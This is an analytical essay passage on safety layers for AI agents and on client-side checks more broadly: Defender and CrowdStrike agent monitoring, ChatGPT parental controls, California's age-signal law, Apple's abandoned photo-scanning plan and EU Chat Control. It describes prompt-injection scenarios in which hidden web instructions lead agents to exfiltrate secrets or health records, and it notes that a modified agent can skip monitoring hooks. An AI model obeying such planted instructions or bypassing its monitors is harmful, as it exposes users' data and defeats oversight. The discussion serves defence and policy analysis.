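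The second, runtime protection, is still a preview. It uses hooks, points in an agent's cycle where another program can inspect what is happening and intervene. Microsoft says Defender checks the user's prompt, each tool call before it runs, and each tool's response. In Microsoft's example, a coding agent opens a documentation page with hidden instructions to read a file of secrets and send the contents to an outside address. Defender finds the instructions in the tool's response and blocks the action before any data leaves the machine.

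Anthropic's probe already scans Claude Code's tool output for malicious instructions, but Defender adds a check by another company, which may catch some that the probe misses.

A company can set runtime protection to block threats, record them without blocking, or do nothing. Tamper protection guards this setting against unauthorised changes. Microsoft advises companies to start by recording threats on a few machines and to review the alerts for one to two weeks before adding more machines. It recommends blocking only once the alerts prove accurate. When Defender blocks an action, the employee sees an explanation in the agent's window and a Windows notification, and the security team receives an alert that identifies the agent and the chain of programs involved. Microsoft's documentation gives no detection or false-alarm rates, so the trial period is a company's best evidence of how well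 the product works on its machines.

The protection currently supports only Claude Code and GitHub Copilot's command-line program, though Microsoft says support for OpenClaw and Codex is "coming soon". It runs only on Windows machines that receive beta updates, and companies have to deploy it with a script because Microsoft's device-management service has no ready-made policy for it. Miller (2026) adds in *Find and Secure Local AI Tools with Defender for Endpoint* that it will require one of Microsoft's Plan 2 licences.

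Hooks also work only if the agent calls them. Microsoft says tamper protection guards Defender's own setting, but this doesn't necessarily stop someone from running a modified agent that never calls the hook. For agents without hooks, Appel's *Configure AI agent runtime protection preview with Microsoft Defender for Endpoint* describes an alternative in which Defender inspects the traffic between the agent and the model. This works only for agents on Microsoft's list, and not for those whose connections use certain security or network methods. An agent whose model runs on the same computer may not send this traffic over the network.

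In March 2026 CrowdStrike also extended its AI monitoring from browser-based applications to desktop ones, according to CRN's *5 Big CrowdStrike Launches For Next-Gen SIEM, AI Security* (2026). That autumn it introduced Falcon Guardian, which it says can find approved and unapproved agents and limit their access while they run. In November it announced an "AI Kill Switch" for Falcon Guardian, along with a combination of hooks and network inspection. These are CrowdStrike's descriptions of its own product, and they don't establish how often it stops a real attack.

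### One rule-setter, many machines

On a company's machines, the security vendor writes most of the detection rules, the security team decides whether to enforce them, and the employee can't change the rules or that decision. This protects the company against careless and malicious users, but one mistake by the vendor can reach every customer at once. In block mode, a rule that wrongly flagged ordinary project files as prompt injection could stop coding agents across thousands of companies. Microsoft's advice to begin by recording alerts protects a company while it introduces the product, but not against a bad rule that arrives a year later. In November 2026, Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026) announced controls that address a similar risk in how security teams roll out changes to Defender.

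Agent developers concentrate control in a similar way. When Anthropic changes the classifier model on its server, the machine's owner has no file to inspect or block, much as CrowdStrike's customers couldn't block the rules. The immediate damage from a failure should be smaller, because Claude Code runs in user mode and refuses an action if the server returns no decision. Users would lose auto mode for a while, but their computers would still start.

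A classifier that began to approve dangerous actions would be harder to catch than CrowdStrike's fault, which caused millions of blue screens and led the company to withdraw the file within 78 minutes. A wrongly approved deletion looks like any other command until somebody notices the data is gone, and each owner may assume it was an isolated accident. Staged releases help with this kind of fault only if the developer checks which actions the new version allows on the first group of machines, as well as whether the program keeps running.

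## Parental controls: rules set for someone else's device

A parental control lets one person set rules for a device or account that another person uses. A company supplies the tool, and a parent chooses the settings that apply to the child. An employer's managed settings work similarly, but a parent has no IT department and depends on what the company has built. Governments now want to set some of the rules themselves. From January 2027, California will require the makers of many operating systems to ask for the age of a device's main user, and the British government plans to make phones and tablets block nude images unless the user has proved they are an adult.

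### ChatGPT's parental controls

OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025. A parent and a teenager link their accounts when one accepts the other's invitation. A parent can link with several teenagers, but a teenager can link with only one parent. OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* lists what the parent can then set.

| Setting | What it controls | Starting position |
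|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content | Extra limits on graphic material, viral challenges, extreme beauty ideals and sexual, romantic or violent role-play | Limits on |
| Memory | Whether ChatGPT uses what it has saved about the teenager | Allowed |
| Voice and images | Whether the teenager can talk to ChatGPT or have it make pictures | Allowed |
| Network access for code | Whether code run by ChatGPT Work can connect to online services | Allowed |
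| Cloud browser | Whether ChatGPT Work can visit public websites in its built-in browser | Allowed |
| Study mode | Whether new conversations start in a mode meant for learning | Off |
| Quiet hours | A period when the teenager's account can't use ChatGPT | Off |

The parent also decides whether OpenAI may use the teenager's conversations to improve its models.

The settings for network access, the browser and study mode are newer than the rest and don't appear among the options pictured in OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing parental controls*. The first two limit what ChatGPT Work can do as an agent, since it can run code and open websites. Both allow access by default, whereas commands that Codex runs on a user's own machine have no network access by default. Turning off network access for code doesn't turn off search, plug-ins or the browser, so a parent has to know that each has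 its own control.

The teenager can't change any of these settings while the accounts are linked, but can unlink the accounts at any time, and OpenAI then notifies the parent. On a company's computer, Defender's tamper protection blocks attempts to change its settings and alerts the security team. ChatGPT alerts the parent but doesn't block the unlinking, so the parent has to deal with it at home. That may be reasonable for a 17-year-old who will soon have full control, but it is less help to the parents of a 13-year-old who ignores them.

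Unlinking doesn't turn a teenager's account into an adult one. In August 2026 OpenAI released ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stricter content limits, and the company automatically enrols users it believes are under 18, according to Engadget's *How to set up ChatGPT's parental controls to protect your teen*. Some protection therefore applies even if no parent has opened the settings. If a parent switches off the extra limits on sensitive content, OpenAI's other protections for minors stay in place. Engadget reports that child safety experts consider the default restrictions too weak.

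Parents can't read the conversations. OpenAI notifies them if it finds signs of a serious risk of self-harm, or if it bans the teenager's account over conversations about violence. Software flags the activity, then a small team of trained reviewers assesses it. The parent receives a text message, email or app notification with only the information OpenAI considers necessary to support the teenager. An employer can collect much more from Copilot, where full logging includes every prompt. The teenager has privacy only from the parent, since the conversations are on OpenAI's servers and its staff may review flagged activity.

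When OpenAI identifies an account holder as 18 or older, it removes the parental controls and tells both the parent and the account holder. The parent can send a new invitation, but the account holder can decline it.

### Uptake, circumvention and effect

OpenAI's guide gives no figure for how many families have linked accounts, but Snap has disclosed one for a similar tool on Snapchat. Its chief executive, Evan Spiegel, told a US Senate committee in January 2024 that about 400,000 of Snapchat's roughly 20 million teenage users in the United States, or 2%, had linked their account to a parent's. This is the company's own count for one app, and other products may do better. But ChatGPT's controls have the same weakness as Snapchat's, because they do nothing until a parent and a teenager both agree to link accounts.

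Figures on circumvention are harder to compare. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, found in 2022 research that about a third of children aged 8 to 17 with a social media profile had an adult's age on it because they had signed up with a false birth date. This shows that asking children their age is unreliable, a problem California's law tries to solve by asking an adult instead. The figure does not measure how many children get around parental controls.

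There is also limited evidence that parental controls reduce harm when families do use them. *Internet Filtering and Adolescent Exposure to Online Sexual Material* (Przybylski and Nash, 2018) compared households with and without internet filters, using existing European survey data and a study of about 1,000 British adolescents whose analysis was fixed in advance. In both, caregivers reported whether they used a filter and young people reported what they had seen. The links between filter use and exposure were inconsistent and too small to matter in practice. In the European data, which were more favourable to filters, at least 17 households would have had to use one to keep one young person from seeing sexual material.

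These studies didn't assign filters at random. Some parents probably install one because their child has already run into trouble, which would make filters look less effective than they are. The filters were also older products that parents had chosen themselves, so a block built into every app and the camera might perform differently. Mariya Stoilova, Monica Bulger and Sonia Livingstone also found mixed results in a later review of research on parental controls, *Do parental control tools fulfil family expectations for child protection?* Some studies found benefits, while others found no effect or strained family relationships.

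Governments cite the low uptake of parental controls as an argument for protection that works by default, and it is a good argument. But the evidence that parental controls work is weak, which is a reason to test default protection before making it compulsory.

### California's age signal

California's Digital Age Assurance Act, also known by its bill number, AB 1043, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October 2025, and the legislature amended it in 2026 with a second bill, AB 1856. Under the amended text, which CalMatters reproduces, the system works as follows:

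1. When someone sets up an account on a computer or phone, the operating system asks for the birth date or age of the device's main user. The person who answers has to be an adult, and for a child's device that means a parent or guardian.
2. The operating system converts the answer into one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over.
3. The app store requests the bracket from the operating system and passes it to any developer who asks for it.
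4. The developer of an app has to request the bracket when the user downloads and launches the app.
5. The developer uses the bracket to comply with whatever other laws apply to users of that age.

Before 1 July 2027, operating system providers must offer a way to enter the user's age on devices set up before 2027.

Under the law, a developer that receives the signal counts as knowing the user's age range, even if it deliberately ignores the signal, so it can no longer avoid duties towards children by claiming not to know that any were among its users. It must rely on the signal unless it has clear and convincing information of its own that the age is different, such as a child's profile that a parent set up within a family's streaming account. No company covered by the act may prompt the user to change the age.

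The state can seek a court order and up to $2,500 per affected child for each negligent violation, or up to $7,500 for each intentional one. A negligent violation that affected 10,000 children could cost as much as $25 million. Only the state's attorney general can bring the case, so the act gives families no compensation. A company that tries in good faith to comply is not liable for a wrong signal, and the act creates no liability when someone other than the main user uses a shared device.

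The act doesn't require anyone to prove the age they enter. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Age verification signals* (2026) explains why the act's supporters think this is the least bad option. Children can easily lie to a website that asks for a birth date. Identity document checks are more reliable, but they leave copies with dozens of companies and exclude people who have no documents. Estimating age from a face or behaviour requires a lot of data and is least reliable around the ages that matter. Under the act, a parent enters the child's age once, and each app receives only an age bracket. That bracket is reliable only if a parent set up the device and entered the correct age.

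An earlier draft of the bill, from July 2025, would have required parental consent before some users could download an app, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Age verification signals* (2025). The Senate later removed the provisions on parental controls, according to the California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025). In the final version, the parent supplies the age, and other laws and the developers determine what happens as a result.

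The Motion Picture Association, which represents film studios and streaming services, asked that developers also be allowed to tell app stores to keep minors out of their apps, so that they would not have to comply. The committee saw some appeal in this for adult-only apps. But it objected that any developer who found the rules for children inconvenient could then exclude children, which would cut them off from useful material and take the decision away from their families.

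### Linux and the open-source exemption

AB 1043 applied to anyone who "develops, licenses, or controls" an operating system, including the volunteers who maintain many versions of Linux. Linux is open source, so anyone can copy, change and share its code. An owner who disliked the age question could remove it.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), an American digital rights group, explained the practical difficulty in a letter to the legislature. It wrote that most open-source systems have no central user accounts, that people download them without giving any personal details, and that small projects have little money for lawyers or fines. One project had already blocked all Californian users in response. Canonical, which makes the popular Linux system Ubuntu, was more cautious. It said in *Ubuntu's response to California's Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043)* that it was taking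 legal advice and had no concrete plans for how, or even whether, Ubuntu would change.

System76, a Colorado computer maker with its own Linux system, Pop!_OS, objected on principle as well. Its founder, Carl Richell, argued that limiting what children can do with a computer limits what they learn. He wrote that most of System76's employees had installed operating systems and created their own accounts before they were 18. He also thought the law would achieve little, because it relies on people to state an age and some will lie.

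Richell then lobbied for an exemption. Colorado was considering a similar bill, and his colleague Soller (2026) told other Linux developers in *On the unfortunate need for an "age verification" API* that Richell had met one of its sponsors in March 2026. The strategy, described in System76's *Colorado and California Exempt Open Source from Age Attestation*, was to win an exemption in Colorado first and use it as a model for California, and both states adopted one.

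In California the exemption became part of AB 1856. The bill's author, Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, had proposed in April that it also extend the law's age signal to browsers and websites, but the legislature dropped that extension in July and kept the exemption. Alajaji (2026) then withdrew EFF's opposition to the bill while maintaining its objections to the original act. Both houses passed AB 1856 in late August with no votes against, according to CyberInsider (2026), and it became law on 10 September.

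The amended act's definition of an operating system provider now excludes anyone who distributes an operating system or application under a licence that lets recipients copy, redistribute and modify it. The act also applies only to systems that have an account setup feature. The status of products that mix open and proprietary software is less clear. Linux Pro Magazine's *California May Exempt Linux from Its Age-Verification Law* notes that SteamOS, a Linux system for playing games, may still fall under the act because it comes with a proprietary store.

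Pop!_OS will not ask users their age. The systemd component, which many Linux systems share, has added a field for the user's birth date, but System76, which develops Pop!_OS, says it ignores the field. Other projects can use it.

The exemption protects Linux developers but doesn't settle how apps will treat Linux users. Before the exemption, Richell predicted that apps and websites would avoid liability by placing anyone without a signal in the youngest bracket, leaving Linux users with a restricted version of the internet. The final act reduces this problem by giving websites no separate duty to request a signal, but app developers still have to decide what to do when an exempt system doesn't provide one. The cautious choices are to treat an adult user as a child or to ask for proof of age, neither of which the Linux projects hoped for.

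Open-source developers are also not exempt in every role. The exemption changes the definition of an operating system provider but not of a developer, so on its wording, the developer of an open-source app in a covered store may still have to request the signal. The same could apply to a local agent downloaded from such a store. AB 1043 sets no limits on running commands or deleting files, so the agent's obligations when a 14-year-old uses it would depend on other laws.

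### Britain's plan for nudity filters

In *New plans to stop children taking, sharing or viewing nude images*, the British government told Apple and Google on 8 June 2026 to make phones and tablets detect and block nude images for children. The companies had three months to respond.

*Lisa Nandy's statement on protecting children online* says that both companies developed changes to their operating systems that make it harder for children to share nude images, and made progress towards blocking such images instead of blurring them. Apple had already linked an age check to features that stop a child from receiving or sharing nude images in its own messaging and video call apps. Nandy, the culture secretary, told Parliament on 8 September that these steps did not match the scale of the problem and that the government would legislate.

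The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* (2026) sets out three principles for the new law. Nobody under 18 should be able to take, view or send a nude image with any feature of the device, including the camera and apps from other companies. The filter must be on by default, so that parents don't have to do anything. Only an adult who passes a robust age check should be able to lift it.

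In September, the government gave no date for the bill and had not settled which devices it would cover. It said it would reconsider the need for a law if companies introduced the protections themselves. The Next Web's *UK will legislate to make Apple and Google block nude images* (2026) reports that the June demand mentioned fines and, as a last resort, possible criminal liability for technology executives.

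Parents would have less say under the British principles than under ChatGPT's controls. A parent can turn off ChatGPT's extra limits on sensitive content for a 17-year-old, but the principles include no parental override. Adults would also count as children until they had verified their age, whereas in California they only have to state it.

The government's figures show a serious problem. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, said that 91% of the reports it dealt with in 2024 contained images that children had made of themselves, often because someone had groomed or coerced them. Its service for young people who want such images taken down received 19 reports of sexual extortion in 2022 and 394 in 2025, though part of that increase may reflect greater awareness of the service. The National Crime Agency supports device restrictions because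 a filter in the camera would act before the image exists, which moderation by websites cannot do.

These figures don't show how many cases a filter would prevent. That depends on how often it recognises an image and how many children have a device that treats them as adults. The filter will also flag some images it shouldn't. The Next Web reports that the companies are concerned about holiday photographs and pictures meant for a doctor. A parent can't easily approve an exception if only a verified adult can lift the filter.

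To block an image before somebody sends it, the phone has to examine it, which is a form of client-side scanning. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London quoted by The Next Web, called this "the least evil approach" but warned that it creates infrastructure for scanning messages.

### Should the state set a minimum?

Nandy argues that the state should act because private companies developed the technology, failed to protect children from some of its worst harms and can't be relied on to move fast enough now. The low uptake of optional controls supports her argument. If protection depends on a parent knowing about a setting, finding it and persuading a teenager to accept it, the children with the least attentive parents get the least protection. A legal minimum covers those children too. It also keeps a company from losing users to a less careful competitor, because both must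 meet the same standard.

Large technology companies reply that the state is taking over decisions that belong to parents. Google, Meta and TikTok made this argument in November 2026 when they sued to stop another Californian law, AB 1709 (Smalley, 2026, *Social media giants sue California to overturn law shielding kids*). The law, due to take effect on 1 January, bans "psychologically exploitative" features for children of 15 and under. The companies also say that it violates free speech. Their argument about parents would be more persuasive if most parents used the tools the companies offer. It is also weaker against a default setting that parents can change than against a fixed rule.

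EFF's objections to AB 1043 concern adults as well as children. It argues that young people have a constitutional right to speak and read online, and that age brackets work poorly in households where several people share a device, which are often poorer households. It also fears that companies worried about liability will demand proof of age even though the act doesn't require it, which would end anonymous use and create new collections of documents that could be stolen.

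The act addresses some of this. It limits the signal to the minimum necessary, bans sharing it for other purposes and, since the amendment, forbids anyone to request it unless a law requires them to. Its protection for good-faith mistakes gives companies less reason to seek information beyond the signal. But these safeguards don't stop a company from asking the user for documents directly, and other laws may push it to do so. After the system has run for a year or so, it should be clearer whether EFF's fear is justified.

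On the evidence so far, California's minimum is easier to defend than Britain's. Entering an age takes an adult a few seconds and reveals little, so not much is lost if the law doesn't help. The British plan could prevent worse harm, but every adult who wants to lift the filter has to prove their age, and every phone needs software that inspects images. Those requirements call for better evidence than figures on the size of the problem. Before the government makes the filters compulsory, a trial could measure how often they miss harmful images or block harmless ones.

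### Children and agent users

The case for parental controls doesn't carry over easily to adults who use local agents. A child usually isn't the device's administrator, so a parent can give the child a restricted account, and the restrictions hold as long as the administrator password stays secret. An adult who uses an agent at home usually has that password, so nobody else in the household can stop them from removing a safety layer.

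The justification differs too. A parent decides for a child because the child can't yet judge some risks, and the arrangement ends at 18. A ban on bypass mode for adults would have no such end date and would need another justification, such as the danger to other people. A rule about defaults is easier to defend, as it would be under Montana's right-to-compute law.

Parental controls have to withstand a user who may want to get around them, whereas most agent safety layers have to restrain only the agent. When a teenager uses a local agent, both risks are present, and a restricted account helps with each. Neither the teenager nor an agent running from that account can change settings reserved for the administrator, but the agent can still delete the teenager's own files, such as homework.

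Legislators who wanted a minimum standard for agents might copy California's exemption for open source. The exemption probably weakens the age signal rules only a little, because most children use phones and computers whose operating systems remain covered. It would weaken a standard for agents much more. OpenClaw's licence lets anyone copy and modify the program, so OpenClaw would be exempt even though it runs commands without asking, while Claude Code, which already checks most commands, would have to comply.

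## Apple's photo scanning plan and the privacy of local checks

Britain's planned nudity filter would examine images on the phone, which sounds more private than sending them to a company. Safety layers for local agents can have the same advantage. When AgentWall compares a command with its policy file, nobody outside the machine receives the command, the name of the file or the decision. The check works without a connection, and no company accumulates users' commands that a hacker could steal or a court could demand.

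A check that runs on the owner's machine can still report to someone else. Apple designed such a check for iPhones in 2021, defended it in detail and then abandoned it.

### What still leaves the machine

A local check doesn't stop an agent from sending the owner's data to a remote model. IMDA warns that OpenClaw's owners may not realise when their files or emails have gone to the model's provider. When an owner approves a request to read a file, the provider usually gets the contents, even if the request was only to read it.

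Records on the machine are private only if other people and programs can't open them. OpenClaw keeps a transcript of each session in the owner's home folder because the agent needs it to continue the conversation. According to its documentation, any user or program with access to the disk can read these transcripts. OpenClaw's audit command therefore checks for loose file permissions and for settings stored in folders that sync with other devices.

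Without records, nobody could reconstruct an accident, although deleting them all would be more private. IMDA advises owners to move OpenClaw's logs out of the temporary folder, which the computer clears at every restart, so that they can trace what the agent did. An owner who does this should also restrict who can read the new folder.

Even if every permission check runs on an employee's company laptop, the employer may receive a copy, as with Copilot's full logging.

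### How Apple planned to match photos

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones and iPads in the United States would check photos for known images of child sexual abuse. The check would apply only to photos being uploaded to iCloud Photos, Apple's online storage. Most technology companies that look for such images do it on their own servers, where they can examine everything a customer has uploaded. Apple wanted to find the illegal images without learning anything about customers' other photos.

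The plan relied on perceptual hashes, which are short numbers that a program computes from images. Visually similar images get the same number, so a copy that someone has resized, slightly cropped or turned black and white still matches the original. Apple called its version NeuralHash. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) and a longer security review that Apple (2021) published the same month describe the process:

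1. Child safety organisations supply hashes of known abuse images. Apple keeps only those that at least two organisations under different governments have supplied independently, encrypts the list and includes it in the operating system.
2. Before uploading a photo, the phone computes its hash and compares it with the encrypted list. A technique called private set intersection hides the result from the phone, so the owner never learns whether a photo matched.
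3. The phone encrypts the result, the hash and a low-resolution copy of the photo in a "safety voucher" and uploads it with the photo.
4. Once an account passes a threshold of about 30 matches, Apple's server can open the vouchers of the matching photos. It can't open the others.
5. The server checks the low-resolution copies with a second, different hash.
6. An Apple reviewer looks at the copies. If they show abuse, the reviewer disables the account and reports it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American non-profit that works with the police. The account holder can appeal.

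Cryptography enforced the threshold, so Apple's staff could not choose to look at matches before an account reached it. Apple gives the example of a secret split into 1,000 shares with a threshold of ten, where any ten shares reveal the secret but nine reveal nothing. Phones would also upload some dummy vouchers so that Apple couldn't count the matches in an account below the threshold.

Apple tested NeuralHash on 100 million photos that were not abuse images and found three false matches. To be cautious, it assumed a rate of one in a million, about 33 times higher, and set the threshold at 30 matches to keep the chance of wrongly flagging a given account below one in a trillion. If false matches are independent, their number in a library of *N* photos roughly follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of *N*/1,000,000. A library would then need nearly six million photos before the chance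 of 30 false matches reached one in a trillion.

It is not quite realistic to assume that false matches are independent, because a burst of near-identical photos could all produce the same one. But those photos would still have to get past the second hash and the reviewer, so Apple's claim that it would almost never report an innocent person by accident is credible. That claim does not cover deliberate attacks or changes to the list.

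### The objections

In October 2021, 14 cryptographers and security researchers published *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 2021), a critique of client-side scanning and of Apple's plan in particular. They contrast client-side scanning with antivirus software, which also scans the owner's files but does so to protect the owner rather than to find evidence against them. Once a phone can search for such evidence, they argue, only policy decisions keep the search from expanding to other material that interests governments.

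Eric Rescorla, then at Mozilla, made the same point about Apple's list on his blog, Educated Guesswork. The software flags any image that matches the list, whether or not it shows abuse. If Apple wanted to find everyone who had copied a particular digital artwork, it could add the artwork to the list. Whoever writes the list therefore sets the rule, and the phone's owner can't read the list.

Apple had prepared for this objection. It planned to ship the same list to every user worldwide and publish a fingerprint of it, which owners could compare with the one on their phones to check that they hadn't secretly been given a different list. Outside auditors could confirm that every entry came from two organisations. If a political photo got onto the list anyway, the reviewers would see that it wasn't abuse and wouldn't report it. Apple also promised to refuse any government request to add other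 material.

These measures protect against a secret change by one organisation or one government. They are weaker against two governments that cooperate (Abelson and colleagues suggest Russia and Belarus) or a law that openly orders Apple to change the system. Apple could also lower the threshold. The critics note that Apple had moved its Chinese users' iCloud data to data centres controlled by a state-owned company, and removed a voting app linked to the opposition leader Alexei Navalny from its Russian store. Its promise to refuse government demands would last only as long as it was willing to risk losing a market.

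An audit couldn't confirm what was on the list either, because abuse images are illegal to possess. Apple and its auditors would have had to trust the organisations' description of the images behind the hashes.

Attackers could also exploit the copy of the software on every phone. iOS 14 already contained an early version of NeuralHash, and outsiders worked out how it functioned in barely two weeks. Within 48 hours of the code's publication, others had made harmless images with the same hash as a chosen target. Someone could send such images to a victim or use them to overwhelm Apple with false alarms. Apple planned to keep a second hash secret on its server and to use human reviewers. These safeguards would probably have protected the victim, but false alarms could still have taken up a lot of the reviewers' time.

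Evasion is harder to prevent. Abelson and colleagues cite an experiment in which nearly invisible changes let 99.9% of the tested images escape detection by a perceptual hash. An offender could also avoid the scan by turning off iCloud Photos. Apple's plan would therefore have caught mainly people who took no precautions. There may be many such people. Facebook's users could expect it to scan, yet it reported more than 20 million suspected cases in a single year, though this is a count of reports rather than of offenders or convictions.

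Apple would have learned much less about ordinary customers from the plan than from scanning everything on its servers. The critics' best argument is that a small change to Apple's software would then have let the company search files that never leave the phone, which it can't do by scanning its own servers. The critics also observe that the expense of ordinary searches limits how many people the police can watch (the average American wiretap cost $119,000 in 2020), whereas scanning every phone costs very little per person.

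### The withdrawal and its costs

Apple cancelled the plan in December 2022, saying in a statement reproduced by Gizmodo that "children can be protected without companies combing through personal data". The Heat Initiative, a child safety campaign, asked Apple to revive the plan in August 2023. Its chief executive, Sarah Gardner, argued that detection respects the privacy of survivors, who have an interest in stopping others from keeping pictures of their abuse.

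Apple (2023) replied that it had concluded it could not practically implement the plan without endangering users' security and privacy. Erik Neuenschwander, its director of user privacy and child safety, asked how users could be sure that nobody had reconfigured such a tool to look for political activity or religious persecution. Apple had claimed to answer that question two years earlier with its audits and its two-government rule. Neuenschwander didn't say which of those safeguards had proved inadequate, but he accepted much of the critics' case.

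The withdrawal protected customers' privacy but also harmed the people in the images. Courts are now considering whether Apple is liable for that harm. West Virginia's lawsuit, which claims that Apple's practices shield abuse material, will stay in state court (Douglas, *Lawsuit Against Apple To Remain In State Court*, 2026). A week later, a judge dismissed a lawsuit over such material on iCloud and said that protecting children should be up to lawmakers (BNN Bloomberg, *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material*, 2026).

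### A check that reports to nobody

Apple kept Communication Safety, another feature it announced at the same time. The feature uses a classifier on a child's device to detect nudity in pictures the child receives or is about to send. When it detects nudity, it warns the child and offers help, and it blurs the picture if the child received it. Apple doesn't receive the picture, the classifier's result or the child's decision.

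In the original design, a parent had to turn the feature on and could ask for a notification if a child under 13 went ahead despite two warnings. The notification didn't include the picture. By August 2023 Apple had turned the feature on by default for all child accounts, extended it to video, and let other companies use the technology in their apps. A related setting warns users of any age about unwanted nude images.

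| | Scan on a company's server | Apple's abandoned plan | Communication Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the check runs | Server | Phone, then Apple's server | Child's device |
| Who decides what to look for | The company, often with lists from child safety organisations | Child safety organisations and Apple | Apple, which supplies the classifier |
| Who receives the result | The company, which may report it | Apple above the threshold, then NCMEC | The child, and in the original design sometimes a parent |
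| How to avoid it | Don't use the service | Turn off iCloud Photos | A parent can turn it off |

The checks in the last two columns run in much the same place, but the results go to very different people. A false alarm from Communication Safety gives a child an unnecessary warning about a harmless picture. Under the abandoned plan, a false report could have led to an adult losing an account and facing a police investigation, which is why Apple needed the threshold, the second hash and the reviewers.

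Abelson and colleagues say their analysis applies no matter whom the scanner notifies. They are right that an update could add reporting to a classifier already on the phone. But most of the harms they describe, such as cheap mass searches by the police, require a report to someone other than the user, so without such a report the objection is to what Apple might do later.

### The European Union's negotiations

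The EU has been arguing about similar rules since 2022, when the European Commission proposed a regulation on child sexual abuse that critics call "Chat Control". The proposal extended scanning to end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. A provider can't inspect these messages on its server, so the check would have to run on the phone, before encryption or after decryption.

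For now, scanning is optional and covers only messages without this encryption. Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) reported that the EU renewed its temporary rules in July 2026. Until 3 April 2028, providers may look for abuse material without an order from the authorities. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo do so. The EU calls this scanning voluntary, but the provider decides whether to do it, not the people whose messages it scans.

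Member states, which negotiate through the Council, want to make voluntary scanning permanent, while the Parliament wants providers to scan only the messages of specific suspects, under a judge's order. In June, *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026) published internal documents that set out this dispute. *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (Rudl, 2026) reports that a sixth round of talks in late September ended without agreement on private chats.

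They also differ on what providers may look for. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), an overview by the anoni.net community, describes a German diplomatic cable of 18 November, according to which at least nine governments want to allow searches for known images, new images and grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online to abuse them. The Parliament would accept only known images. The choice also affects accuracy, because software can match known images against a list, while detecting new images and grooming requires a classifier to interpret the content. Abelson and colleagues expect that searching messages for keywords, such as those on Europol's list of about 5,000 words for drugs and guns, would flag many hunters and writers.

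By the summer, negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out. That agreement now looks less secure because Ireland, which chairs the Council's talks, has proposed removing the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning, according to a document leaked on 1 December. Reuter (2026) reports in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that the German Bar Association warns this could permit client-side scanning. The change would not by itself require any company to scan phones, but it would remove a clear legal obstacle.

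Breyer (2026), who campaigns against the proposal, reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 scientists have signed an open letter against untargeted scanning. The next round of talks is due on 8 December. If that round fails, the temporary rules continue, with encrypted messages excluded.

Most of this dispute is about who may order a search and for what, and only the clause on encryption affects where the search runs. A judge's order against one suspect could lead to a scan on that person's phone. But a company can scan millions of people on its own servers without any order, and moving such a scan onto their phones doesn't make it targeted.

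### One medical file, three safety layers

The same two questions apply to agents: where the check runs, and who writes its rules and receives its results. Suppose a woman asks her local agent to summarise her latest test results, and it proposes to open a file called "oncology-results.pdf".

In one arrangement, she has written a policy file that requires her approval for anything in her health folder. The program compares the file's path with the rule and shows her a prompt, without reporting the check to anyone else. If she approves and the model is remote, its provider receives the test results. If she refuses, the results stay on her machine, but the provider already has the file's name because its model proposed opening it. Keeping both the name and the results on her machine would require a local model.

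A remote classifier receives the proposed action before the agent opens the file. If it works like the one in Claude Code's auto mode, it also receives her request but not the output of the agent's tools, so it gets the file's name but not the diagnosis. In this case the name reveals a lot. The check gives a company little new information if it runs both the model and the classifier. But if another company runs the classifier, or the model is local, the check discloses the name to someone who would not otherwise have had it, even if the classifier blocks the action.

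Now suppose she is using a work laptop, and her employer has installed a check that recognises health records locally and reports them to the security team. A minimal report might contain only the time and the rule that the agent triggered. A full report could also include the command and the text of the file. Her employer could then learn that she has cancer, even though the check, and perhaps the model, ran entirely on the laptop.

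| Safety layer | Who sets the rule | Who else learns of the proposed action through the check | Who else learns the contents through the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local policy file | The owner | Nobody | Nobody |
| Remote classifier | Mainly its operator | The operator | Nobody, if the classifier receives no tool output |
| Local check with reports | The employer | The security team, if the report names the file | The security team, if the report includes them |

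The table leaves out what the model's provider receives during ordinary work. Once the agent has opened the file, no choice of safety layer changes what the provider receives. The employer may have a good reason for its rule, such as keeping patients' records off unapproved systems. A report with only the time and the rule would often be enough for that, and the security team could ask her about the rest.

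### What a purely local check misses

Keeping everything on the machine also makes some attacks harder to detect. Abelson and colleagues explain that a server can group similar content from many accounts, and that spam filters improve daily because millions of people click "report spam". A server can also run larger models and keep its methods secret.

Suppose a malicious web page tells thousands of agents to upload health records to the same address. A server that handled their requests could detect the repeated address after a few cases. A local check on each laptop would process only one upload to an unfamiliar site, and if it allowed the upload, the developer would never find out that it had failed. Owners can still download new rules without sending anything back, as they do with antivirus updates, but somebody has to report the attack before anyone can write a rule for it.

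A small classifier on the machine can make up for part of this, because it recognises things that nobody has put on a list. Communication Safety does this with pictures on a phone, but Apple's security review gives no error rate for the classifier, so the review doesn't show how well it works. Nudity can also be detected from the picture alone, whereas the danger of a command often depends on what the user wanted. For example, opening the oncology file is right if the woman asked for a summary but alarming if she asked for a weather forecast.

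A small local classifier is therefore more promising for some jobs than for others. It has a fair chance of detecting a web page with instructions for the agent to ignore its user, or a command that uploads a folder of login keys. It is less likely to judge correctly whether the user consented to an action. Misjudging consent was the main weakness of Anthropic's server-side classifier, and a model small enough to run beside the agent on a laptop will probably be worse at it.

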